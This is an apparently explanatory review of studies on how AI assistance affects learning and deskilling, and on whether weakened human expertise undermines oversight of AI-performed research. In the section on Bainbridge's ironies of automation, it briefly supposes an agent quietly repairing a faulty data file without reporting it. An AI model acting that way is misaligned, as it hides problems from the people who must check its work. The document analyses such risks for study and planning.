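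## What studies have measured about skill and AI assistance

To find out whether people who use AI learn less than people who don't, researchers have to test both groups without it. Most studies of AI at work measure only what people produce while they have it. The studies that test people without it have mostly involved programmers, school pupils, undergraduates and doctors. Some found that AI assistance reduced learning, and others found that it increased learning. Much of the difference seems to depend on how much of the thinking people left to the AI.

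### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two tasks in Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. The participants all wrote Python, the language that Trio extends, at least once a week, but none had used Trio before. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see their code and write the complete solution. Everyone could also search the web and read instructions, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*

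Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that ran alongside other functions, and a function that looked up records and handled missing ones. They then took a 14-question quiz without AI, which tested whether they could find errors, read code and understand the library's main concepts. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing because people can easily fix syntax mistakes with an AI query or a web search. The quiz therefore came fairly close to testing what someone needs to know to supervise AI-written code.

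The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point scale, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). A gap of that size means the average programmer with AI scored below about 77 per cent of those without it. Each group had only 26 people, so the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the true loss could be small or very large. Shen and Tamkin describe the gap as 17 per cent. That fits the average scores of 50 and 67 per cent that Scientific American reports, but 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent.

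The AI group was not significantly faster on average, though four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on the questions about finding errors. Those without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which may be how they learned to recognise them. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

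They also watched the screen recordings and sorted the people in the AI group by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find errors or check the code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
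| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 per cent on the quiz. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69 per cent, close to the 67 per cent average of the group without AI. So people who used the assistant to understand the code seem to have learned about as much as people who had no assistant. People who had it write everything finished only two and a half minutes sooner than those who asked it about concepts.

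These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Stronger programmers may be more likely to ask about concepts, and they would have done better on the quiz anyway. Someone who asks for help with one error after another may already be confused. The table therefore suggests which ways of using AI preserve learning, but it can't show that people would learn more if they changed how they use it.

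Like a biologist facing an unfamiliar type of analysis, some of these programmers had relevant experience but needed a new skill to finish the job. Shen and Tamkin told them to work as fast as they could, as a scientist with a deadline might. The experiment took about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it can't show what people would remember a month later or whether they would catch up with more practice.

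The assistant also did less than an orchestrating system does, since participants still had to decide what to ask and put the code in place. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with an agent, because some participants seemed to think about the task while wording their questions. This is plausible, but their experiment did not include an agent.

*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026), a survey of developers, suggests that programmers have fewer of these learning experiences at work when they use AI. Developers reported that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code less often with a debugger, learned fewer new languages and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. But they reported finding and fixing bugs about as often as without it, so they may still get some of the practice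 that seems to have helped the programmers in the experiment. The survey relied on developers' own accounts and did not test their skills.

### One tutor that gives answers and another that gives hints

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of assistant among nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised on problems, and then they took an exam without help.

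The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. The first group had only their books and notes. The second also had an unrestricted chatbot that used OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a guarded tutor that used the same model with instructions to give hints but not the full answer. The instructions also contained the correct solutions and the mistakes pupils typically make.

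During practice, pupils with the unrestricted chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with only books, and pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127 per cent higher. On the exam, the chatbot group's average score was 17 per cent lower than that of the group with books, a statistically significant difference. The guarded tutor group did about as well as the group with books, with no statistically significant difference.

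Pupils with the unrestricted chatbot learned less but did not think they had. Judged by practice scores alone, both assistants would have seemed a great success.

Teenagers practising problems that their teachers chose, each with a known answer, are less like working scientists than Shen and Tamkin's programmers are. But in this experiment the researchers decided which assistant each pupil used, so the difference between the two assistants can't be explained by stronger pupils choosing the better one.

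### A physics tutor that improved learning

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, Kestin and colleagues (2025) found that an AI tutor could help students learn more than a good class did. The participants were 194 Harvard undergraduates in an introductory physics course. Each student learned one topic at home with an AI tutor and another in class, so the researchers could compare the two methods within the same student. They also varied which topic students learned with each method.

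The tutor ran on GPT-4. In the classes, students worked through problems in groups while instructors helped, a method that usually works better than a lecture. Students took a short test before and after each lesson, and their median improvement was more than twice as large with the tutor as in class. The researchers estimated the effect at between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. The median student spent 49 minutes with the tutor, compared with 60 in class.

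The course's teachers gave the tutor a worked solution to each problem and instructed it to reveal one step at a time, keep its answers short and encourage students to think before it explained. Students could also work at their own pace, which they can't do in a large class. The experiment doesn't show which of these features produced the gain.

The study by Kestin and colleagues is good evidence that a language model can teach physics, but it covered only two lessons and tested students soon after each one, so the gain may have faded. More importantly for scientists, the tutor's only purpose was to teach, whereas a doctoral student who asks an orchestrating system for a finished figure is using it for a different purpose.

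### What could explain both the harms and the gains

Most of these results are consistent with the idea that people learn more when they have to work out an answer before they see it. The guarded tutor and the physics tutor both made students do some of the work, while the unrestricted chatbot would do all of it on request. Shen and Tamkin's assistant could be used either way, and the people who learned most used it to understand the code. That pattern agrees with older research on desirable difficulties.

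Other trials also found that the effect of AI assistance varied with how people used it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. People who had used the assistant to explain concepts gained most, while those who had used it to write text lost their gains when they had to work without it. In another set of trials with a total of 1,222 participants, AI assistance improved immediate results but lowered later performance without it by about 0.42 standard deviations, mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

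The same review describes an experiment by Fan and colleagues in which 117 people wrote essays. ChatGPT improved the essays, but the researchers found no difference in how much the writers learned about the subject or how much of that knowledge they could apply elsewhere. The writers who used ChatGPT also monitored their own work less.

Most of these experiments randomly assigned access to AI but let people choose how to use it. Comparing people who asked for explanations with those who asked for solutions therefore has the same weakness as Shen and Tamkin's table. Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the kind of assistant pupils used, but their two assistants differed in more than one way. The guarded tutor was given the correct solutions, while the unrestricted chatbot had to solve the problems itself and often made mistakes, so some of the harm could have come from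 pupils learning from wrong answers.

Wrong answers are less likely to explain the programmers' results, because Shen and Tamkin's assistant could write correct code for both tasks. People still learned less when they let it write the code. Better models may therefore not solve this problem in orchestrating systems. A more accurate system would give students better analyses to read but less reason to work through one themselves.

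The evidence that thoughtful use prevents harm is stronger than the evidence that it helps people learn more than they would without AI. Neither the guarded tutor nor the more thoughtful use of the programming assistant clearly raised scores above those of people who worked without AI. Kestin and colleagues found a large gain and Contractor and Reyes a modest one, so improvement is possible, but it may depend on a tool designed for teaching or on users who want to learn. An orchestrating system can explain its analysis if the user asks, but by default it finishes the work first.

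### Doctors working without AI after using it

The studies so far concern non-acquisition, because the participants were learning something new. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) looked for deskilling in 19 doctors at four centres in Poland, each of whom had performed at least 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI system analysed the camera's images and marked possible growths on the screen.

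After the centres introduced the system, doctors could use it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If patients were equally likely to have adenomas in both periods, doctors missed them in about six more patients per hundred in the later period.

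The researchers did not have a group of doctors who never received the AI system, so they could not fully separate the effect of AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the centres at the same time. For example, patients in the second period may have been younger or healthier, and so had fewer adenomas to find. The researchers adjusted for factors such as age and sex, but could adjust only for differences they had recorded.

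The workload may also have changed. The study counted 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those done with AI, which was 74 per cent more than in the first. Doctors with more examinations to do may spend less time on each one and so miss more adenomas, even if they have lost no skill.

The results with AI also raise doubts about whether doctors lost skill. On days when doctors had the system, they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before it arrived. The difference could be due to chance. But if the system works, and the only change was that doctors had become worse without it, their results with it should have been at least as good as before. A change in patients or workload could explain why detection rates were lower both with and without the system.

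Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less able. They did almost half of their examinations in the second period without AI, so they still had plenty of practice. They may have become used to waiting for a mark on the screen and looked less carefully when none could appear. The researchers suggest that doctors may become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" without AI. Lapses of attention might disappear within days of switching the system off for good, whereas a lost ability would take longer to recover. The study can't distinguish between the two. Yuichi Mori, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm the effect.

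Colonoscopists do one visual task hundreds of times a year and have seconds to notice a growth. The closest equivalent in research is probably glancing through many plots to spot the odd one. Choosing a statistical test is slower and less frequent, and people can look up the rules. The AI in the study was an image-recognition system that only marked places to look, while the doctor still carried out the whole examination. If even this kind of help can weaken performance within three months, handing over entire analyses might too, but the study's results are too uncertain, and colonoscopy is too different from research, to estimate by how much.

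Accounting is closer to office-based research. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information systems researcher at the Hanken School of Economics in Helsinki, studied a group of accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When the system was taken away, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, according to Scientific American. The system didn't use AI, but like an orchestrating system it carried out whole procedures. The case suggests that professionals can lose procedural skills after years of not using them. It doesn't show whether the accountants also became worse at noticing when a set of accounts was wrong, which is closer to what a supervising scientist needs to do.

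### Hands-on laboratory work

Orchestrating systems can also advise people on laboratory work, where a written answer may not be enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models from mid-2025. Both groups could use the internet. Only 5.2 per cent of the people with AI (about four) and 6.6 per cent of those without it (about five) completed the core series of tasks.

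The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the other group (p = 0.059). Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI could have helped a lot or made things slightly worse.

Participants could use AI throughout this trial, so it measured what novices could do with help rather than what they had learned. Unlike the other studies, it involved real laboratory work. Its results fit Collins's finding that people struggle to learn practical techniques from written sources alone, although newer models may give better advice.

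### What people think has happened to their skills

Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) describes a survey that asked Claude users, among other things, how capable they felt. In March 2026, 2,192 people took part, and 624 of them answered again in September. Over those six months, their average rating of their own capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 on a five-point scale, according to News' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026). Among people aged 18 to 24, it fell by 0.27 points, three times the overall drop.

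The overall fall is equivalent to nine in every hundred people lowering their rating by one point, and the fall among the youngest group is equivalent to 27 in every hundred doing so. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that ratings fell most for the statement "I am building new skills and knowledge". Anthropic's researchers interpret this as people feeling that their learning had slowed, not that they had lost knowledge. If so, the survey is more relevant to people not acquiring skills than to deskilling.

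The researchers do not attribute the decline to Claude, because changes in people's use of it did not explain the change in how capable they felt. People who used Claude more in September than in March felt, if anything, slightly more capable, though this link did not remain statistically significant under the study's strictest correction for testing many relationships. The season could have contributed to the decline, since many young people start a course or a job in September, and being new at something can make anyone feel less capable.

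The absence of a link with usage doesn't rule out an effect from Claude. A student who spends an hour asking for explanations has the same usage as one who spends an hour having Claude write essays, but the experiments suggest that they would learn different amounts. If some users gained skills and others lost them, the effects could cancel out in the average. The survey also had no comparison group of non-users, so it can't show whether other young people's confidence fell in the same period.

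Only 28 per cent of the original participants completed the second survey, and those who had cut back on Claude were more likely to drop out, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic: cómo se usa la IA importa más que cuánto*. Losing them matters because they could best show what happens to confidence when usage falls. Someone who stopped using Claude because they felt their skills slipping might well have ignored the second survey. The participants were paid volunteers, a large share of them heavy users, and Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using an established scale.

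In interviews, 25 per cent of participants aged 18 to 24 said at least one of their skills had got worse since they started using AI, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 45 and over. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, the skills people most often said had declined were writing code line by line, thinking independently and drafting text. The outlet also reports that 39 per cent of the skills people said they had improved depended on continued access to AI.

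People who reported losing a skill did not rate their overall capabilities lower. Anthropic's researchers suspect that many now count what they can do with AI as part of their own ability. If so, self-ratings would be a poor measure of the ability to work without AI, because they could stay high while that ability declined. Self-ratings can be accurate, though. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers with AI reported learning less than the others did, and they also scored lower on the quiz.

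The survey isn't evidence that AI has made scientists less skilled, because it covers Claude users in general and measures feelings about everyday life and work. A doctoral student who responded might have felt less capable because a project was going badly, because an agent was doing the interesting parts, or because they had got a new supervisor in September. The results are a good reason to study young people more closely, which Anthropic plans to do with a group that includes people who don't use Claude.

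### No trial has tested scientists who use these systems

No known trial measures how well scientists, doctoral students or professional data analysts do research without AI after using an orchestrating system. The surveys of scientists record how they use AI and what they think of it. Trials of finished work, such as METR's with experienced programmers, measure speed.

The closest evidence on data analysis comes from business consultants without a technical background. Shen and Tamkin summarise an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which AI allowed the consultants to do data science tasks they couldn't do before, but the improvement did not last once they lost access. Wiles and colleagues therefore compared AI to an "exoskeleton". A biologist who asks Claude Science for a statistical analysis is in a similar position, and probably shouldn't expect to learn to do such analyses just by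 receiving them.

The results apply best to students and to scientists working outside their own field. People who let AI do an unfamiliar task usually learn less than people who do it themselves, and there is no obvious reason why scientists would be an exception. An orchestrating system takes over more of the task than the chat assistants in these experiments, so the loss from a single analysis could be larger. But doctoral students have years to make up for it, and supervisors and colleagues who ask them questions. An hour-long experiment can't show whether these opportunities to learn outweigh the loss.

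These findings apply less well to experienced scientists working in their own field. Their judgement might fade after years of delegating work, but the colonoscopy and accounting studies provide only weak evidence on that. The experiments also mostly tested knowledge that people had just had a chance to learn, and none tested whether people could identify what was wrong with a plausible but invalid scientific analysis.

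A trial could do that by randomly assigning doctoral students to use an orchestrating system or do their own analyses for several months, then having all of them judge a mix of sound and faulty analyses without AI. A common rule of thumb is that each group needs about 16/d² people, where d is the expected difference in standard deviations. If the effect were 0.42, as in the trials with 1,222 participants, each group would need about 90 students.

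It would be harder to keep the comparison group from using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 per cent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did after a stricter warning. They solved this by changing the recruitment platform and recording participants' screens. Recording is feasible for an hour but not for months of a doctorate. If a quarter of the comparison group used AI as much as the other group did, the measured effect would shrink from 0.42 to about 0.32, and each group would need about 160 students to detect it.

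Researchers could avoid some of this by having every student do some types of analysis with the system and others without it, much as Kestin and colleagues had each student learn one topic each way. Students might accept this more readily than a complete ban, and the trial would need fewer people because each student would serve as their own comparison. It would show what a student misses by delegating a particular kind of analysis. But it would probably underestimate the effect of delegating everything, because the students would still be practising on the analyses they did themselves.

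## Whether lost skill weakens later oversight

The worry that automation weakens the skills of the people who supervise it goes back at least to the early 1980s. In industrial control rooms, designers had automated much of the work and left operators to watch the machine and take over when it failed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that this gave operators the hardest tasks while taking away the practice that had prepared them.

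An operator usually takes over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs more skill than on a normal day. But someone who has spent months watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Bainbridge thought that knowledge also fades without use, because people recall most easily what they use often, and learn how a plant behaves only by applying what they know and seeing whether it was right. The first operators of automated plants had previously run them by hand, and she reported a concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have.

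Scientists such as Matthew Schwartz, who learned their fields long before they delegated any work, are in the same position as those first operators.

A scientist can nearly always stop, leave a result unpublished and spend a week finding out what is wrong, whereas a plant operator may have seconds to react and a pilot can't switch off an aircraft in the air. Oversight in research therefore depends much more on noticing a reason to stop than on taking over under pressure. Bainbridge warned that an automatic controller can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control. An agent that repairs a faulty data file without reporting it can hide a problem in a similar way.

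Applied to research, the argument has four premises:

1. Sound oversight needs expertise.
2. Expertise needs practice.
3. Delegation removes that practice.
4. Nothing else replaces it.

If all four premises are true, a field that delegates its analyses will eventually have fewer people who can oversee them. But each premise can be partly true, so it is harder to establish how large the loss will be than to establish that there will be one.

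### Whether AI reviewers can replace experts

If reviewer agents became good enough, a laboratory might not need anyone who could find faults without them, and letting human skill decline might even be sensible.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker, which is sometimes unavailable, and decides how much practice to pay for so that its staff can find errors themselves. In the model, a better checker leaves fewer errors for skilled staff to catch while it is running, so the organisation pays for less practice.

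In a numerical example, the organisation with the best checker catches 99.3 per cent of errors while the checker works, and the one with the worst catches 86.8 per cent. But the first organisation stops routine practice altogether, and when its checker first fails, it catches only 21.5 per cent of errors, while the second catches 75.0 per cent. The gap shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods because the first organisation starts retraining at once.

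These figures come from assumptions rather than a real organisation, and they partly support relying on the checker. The better checker would catch more errors overall unless it was unavailable more than about 19 per cent of the time, even if detection stayed at its lowest level throughout every failure. Gan and Gan accept that a better checker can lower an organisation's total costs while leaving it less prepared for a failure.

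The model is hard to apply to science mainly because it assumes people know when the checker has failed. During an outage, a laboratory can wait for the service to come back, but a reviewer agent given an unfamiliar kind of data may approve a bad analysis as confidently as a good one. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the two can share blind spots.

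Someone also has to test the reviewer agent on analyses whose faults experts have identified independently. This takes far fewer experts than checking every analysis. The first premise therefore holds for fields without formal proofs or quick experiments, but such a field may need only a few well-placed experts instead of one in every laboratory.

### How much practice an expert needs

Experienced scientists could delegate most analyses and do some themselves to keep their skill. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift.

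Regulators in the United States require a minimum amount of practice in some jobs. According to Gan and Gan, a nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep active status. That is 56 or 60 hours, or about 11 per cent of full-time work. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days. If scientists' skills fade no faster than these, doing one analysis in ten by hand might be enough to maintain them.

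But these rules don't prove that the required amount of practice is enough, and the research that Gan and Gan review gives some reason for caution. In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice predicted how well they flew a precise manual approach better than total flying experience, so experience alone doesn't preserve a skill. In another study, pilots who relied on automation kept their physical control of the aircraft better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Judging an analysis is more like using those thinking skills.

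Doing a sample of analyses by hand also works only for people who already have the skill. A doctoral student who did one in ten by hand would get the equivalent of six months' practice in five years. The second premise is therefore true of both students and supervisors, but delegation is a much greater risk for students.

### Practice of a different kind

Scientists who direct an agent still practise stating the problem, reading the results and deciding what to do next, and they may do this for many more analyses than before. If research comes to depend on these skills, losing others may not matter.

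*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) separates judgement, which is knowing what to want and what counts as success, from the ability to evaluate an output. It argues that delegation doesn't obviously weaken judgement, but that the ability to evaluate probably weakens without practice. Supervisors need both, and a scientist who delegates could get better at choosing questions but worse at noticing wrong answers.

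Reading more output doesn't necessarily give scientists practice in evaluating it. Plant managers used to make operators keep a log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Supervising an agent is useful practice if scientists predict a result or question a choice, and then find out whether they were right.

Chu (2026) argues in *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* that society will highly value trustworthy people who can keep up with the machines and direct them. He may be right about the demand for such people, but this claim doesn't address the supply. Employers would also value them highly if they were scarce because few new researchers were learning these skills.

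Some evidence suggests that doctoral students are delegating work that used to train them. In *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?*, Gross, Shvadron and Zhang (2026) used software to check for AI-generated text in the dissertation abstracts of about 226,000 people who earned STEM doctorates in the United States. The software detected none before 2023, but some in 29 per cent of the abstracts from 2026. Fewer than 5 per cent of that year's dissertations disclosed any use of AI.

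Gross and colleagues argue that writing is part of a scientist's training because people often find flaws in their logic and methods when they have to state their ideas precisely. But the software can't show whether a student worked out the argument before asking for a draft, or who did the analysis. The study therefore supports the third premise for writing, but only suggests that something similar may be happening with analysis.

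Within the same programme and year, graduates whose dissertations contained AI-written text were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Weaker training could explain this, but students who already planned to leave academia may also have put less effort into their dissertations. If so, the graduates who go on to supervise academic research would have delegated less to AI than the average suggests.

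### Training without the routine work

The fourth premise is the weakest, because trainers in other professions have successfully replaced some routine practice. Gan and Gan cite medical research in which simulation combined with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. Catalini and colleagues expect AI to generate practice exercises that help people master a skill sooner.

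Biologists have also argued for using the systems in training. In *Towards a research renaissance*, Call, Sanchez-Lanier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI can help early-career researchers start asking scientific questions sooner by lowering technical barriers, as long as mentors guide them carefully.

Bainbridge pointed out that training on a simulator can give people experience of rare faults, but only those that someone already knows about. Trainers can also teach general strategies, but learning to recognise familiar faults doesn't fully prepare someone for an unfamiliar one. A student who has practised on planted errors may spot the next cell-by-cell test but still miss a problem that no instructor thought to include.

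Other training could replace the lost practice, but probably only if someone provides the time and money for it. Students used to learn by doing routine analysis that laboratories needed anyway, whereas training exercises take time away from producing results. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people so rarely have to step in. A laboratory head may find it hard to justify that investment after a year without a visible mistake.

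### A field with 100 capable checkers

The loss of skill could build up slowly. Suppose a field has 100 researchers, all of whom can recognise a faulty analysis. Each year five leave and five newly trained researchers replace them. If all five newcomers can also recognise a faulty analysis, the number of capable checkers stays at 100.

Now suppose that all five still earn doctorates and find jobs, but that only half have learned to recognise a faulty analysis. The number of capable checkers, N, then follows

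N next year = 0.95 × N + 2.5,

so that after t years

N = 50 + 50 × 0.95ᵗ.

The number falls to about 80 after ten years. It then keeps falling towards 50, at which 2.5 people leave and 2.5 join each year.

Output can rise throughout. The table assumes that agents increase the field's output by 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Researchers | Capable checkers | Output | Output per capable checker | The same, if no skill were lost |
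|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100 | 89 | 161 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 80 | 259 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 100 | 68 | 673 | 9.9 | 6.7 |

A university that counts staff, doctorates and papers would see no sign of trouble, because the loss of skill appears only in the third column, which universities don't usually measure. But most of the extra work for each checker comes from the growth in output. After ten years, each would have 2.6 times as much to check even if every new researcher were fully capable, and lost skill raises this to 3.2 times. A field in this position would need faster ways of checking even if its training had not failed.

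The decline disappears if ten new researchers join each year instead of five, because five of the ten would become capable and replace the five capable people who leave. Agents might attract more people by removing technical barriers, but the field would eventually have to employ 200 researchers to keep 100 who can check an analysis.

The prediction of 50 checkers assumes that the other half of each year's entrants never gain the ability. If they gain it five years after joining, the number of checkers falls to about 89 and stays there. No study of AI assistance has lasted long enough to test whether people catch up.

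Without late learning, the decline would be slow to reverse. If the field discovered the problem after ten years and redesigned a five-year doctorate, the number of checkers would fall to about 73 before the first properly trained researchers finished. Gan and Gan make the same point. If an organisation loses a tenth of its capability each period and new training takes four periods to have an effect, it must start with 1.37 times the capability it needs.

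The model assumes that every check costs the same. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that checks would become more expensive if there were fewer evaluators, so people would stop checking some work they check now. It also warns that standards may look stable for years while fewer junior people gain deep experience.

Counting the people assigned to checking can mislead, because a field can expand one part of its checking much faster than another. Gan and Gan report that submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, rose by 59.8 per cent between 2024 and 2025. The list of peer reviewers more than doubled over the same period, as the conference introduced a rule requiring reciprocal reviewing. But the number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help to decide, rose by only 31.9 per cent, so each had about 14.1 submissions, up from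 11.6. These figures don't show whether decisions became worse.

### What a laboratory gains from a student

Kelvin Lau, a researcher at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, told Mackenzie that laboratory heads under pressure to win grants might use AI to speed up their work instead of hiring new scientists. His question for academic institutes was, "is your mission more productivity or to teach the next generation?"

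Toby Murray, who studies computer security, describes in *A PhD is an apprenticeship in research* (The Conversation, 2026) how he used ChatGPT and Claude Code to develop a mathematical theory, write programs and translate the proofs into a form that a computer could check. He estimates that six weeks of full-time work produced research that might have taken a doctoral student under his supervision at least a year. Murray thinks he learned as much as he would have with a student, but no student learned anything from the project.

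Using an agent can save money and finish a project sooner while taking up more of the professor's time. Murray's project took six weeks of his own time, or about 240 hours at 40 hours a week. With a student it would have taken a year, but most of that time would have been the student's. A supervisor who meets a student for an hour a week spends about 50 hours in a year, plus time reading drafts. Some professors may therefore still prefer to have a student, even if they care only about output.

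*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models apprenticeships in which beginners work beside an expert to learn skills that are hard to write down. Beginners have no savings and can't borrow against their future earnings, so they can offer only their labour in exchange for training. In the model, automating beginners' tasks raises output immediately but makes their labour less valuable to the experts who could teach them most. Some beginners move to less skilled experts, learn less and later become worse teachers, which can slow growth even if the number of beginners' jobs stays the same.

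The effect reverses if automation saves so much supervision time that the best experts take on more beginners in total. In science, a leading professor with agents might run the same projects with two students instead of six, or run many more projects and take on ten. Ide thinks early evidence on generative AI looks more like displacement, but that evidence comes from the general job market and doesn't yet show where the displaced beginners went.

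*Training in the Age of AI* (Garicano and Rayo, 2025) compares the value a trained person produces with AI to the value AI produces alone. If the first is more than e (about 2.72) times the second, apprenticeships remain at least as profitable as they were before AI. Below that ratio, training becomes shorter and further advances in AI could make apprenticeships collapse. If an agent alone produced work worth $10,000 a month, a trained scientist using it would have to produce work worth more than about $27,000 a month to keep apprenticeships at least as profitable as before. The ratio would be high in fields where unsupervised analyses are often wrong and low where a computer can check the result. Universities also receive money specifically to train students, so they may keep apprenticeships that a company would end.

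Students may also put too little effort into building their own expertise, because much of the benefit goes to other people. A researcher who can recognise a faulty analysis protects colleagues and readers too. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) discusses an economic model by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues in which AI answers people's immediate questions, so they stop making the effort that also informed everyone else, and shared knowledge declines. It collapses only if people cut their effort sharply once AI meets their immediate needs, which a student who still wants to understand the answer would not do.

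In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, Minas Karamanis points out that most doctoral students leave academia within a few years, so their department gets the papers they write but little of the benefit of training them well.

### What the survey of social scientists measured

Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers ran Anthropic's survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents more than once a week. The rate among tenured professors was less than half as high.

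Early-career researchers delegate more often than those who have finished training, as one would expect from the argument about lost practice. But nearly three-quarters of the students and postdocs were not regular users. Junior researchers also do more of the coding in many projects, so a student who delegates half of their coding may still get more practice than a professor who delegates none. The survey didn't test skill, and recruiting people by offering access to Claude probably attracted those already interested in AI.

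Users of coding agents had posted about 75 per cent more working papers over the previous six months than other researchers in the same discipline and at the same career stage, though the users may have been more productive to begin with. They had not submitted significantly more papers to journals. Journal submissions may take longer to catch up, since the agents were new. Or agents may help more with starting a project than with the final work needed to satisfy reviewers.

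The survey is the first stage of a larger study that includes a randomised experiment in which researchers receive access to Claude Code. The experiment was still running when Anthropic published the survey in May 2026. It should give much better evidence on productivity, and the team also plans to assess the content of the papers. But the team has not announced a test of how well participants can judge an analysis without the agent.

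The experiment may also miss the people most at risk. In a recruitment notice apparently for the same study, Lyttelton and Wilmers invited researchers with an empirical paper from the previous six months, from third-year doctoral students to full professors. This excluded first- and second-year students, who have the most to learn from doing their own analyses.

### Hiring: reports, fears and data

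In February 2026, Nature published interviews with more than 40 researchers about AI and scientific jobs. Dnevnik.hr's *I znanstvenici osjećaju nelagodu zbog AI-ja* summarises the debate. Nanshu Lu of the University of Texas said that people there had become much more cautious about taking on doctoral students and postdocs, partly because of uncertain funding and partly because of AI. Her colleague Claus Wilke warned that this caution might produce more research per dollar for a while but cause the training of scientists to collapse and lead to a long-term decline.

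Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford University, considers the role of research programmer obsolete. Hannah Wayment-Steele, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, would have been glad to hire one five years ago but no longer sees the need. These first-hand accounts show how two people who run laboratories now think about hiring, but they don't show how many positions have disappeared. A research programmer also isn't necessarily training to become an independent scientist.

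The collapse Wilke describes remains a prediction. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, likewise lists the loss of entry-level research jobs and the deskilling of researchers as risks that science needs to manage, not as measured changes. *AI and the PhD student friend or foe* reports that 65 per cent of almost 3,800 doctoral students in a Nature survey worried that AI weakens thinking, research and writing skills.

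The measured falls in junior employment are mainly in occupations outside scientific research. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* cites a 2025 analysis in which employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to others, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists other possible reasons for the gap between junior and senior employment in software, including interest rates, tax changes and a correction after over-hiring. It adds that studies using data on individual firms find either no effect of AI or only a recent one.

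Research jobs can disappear for other reasons too. *Survey of US postdocs finds threefold increase in job losses* (Udesky, 2025) appeared in July 2025, almost a year before Anthropic released Claude Science. We therefore can't tell from a count of lost positions how many laboratories chose an agent over a trainee. Researchers would have to compare similarly funded laboratories that do and don't use agents heavily. If Ide is right, they would also have to record which scientists the students train with, because the number of students could stay the same while fewer of them train with the best scientists.

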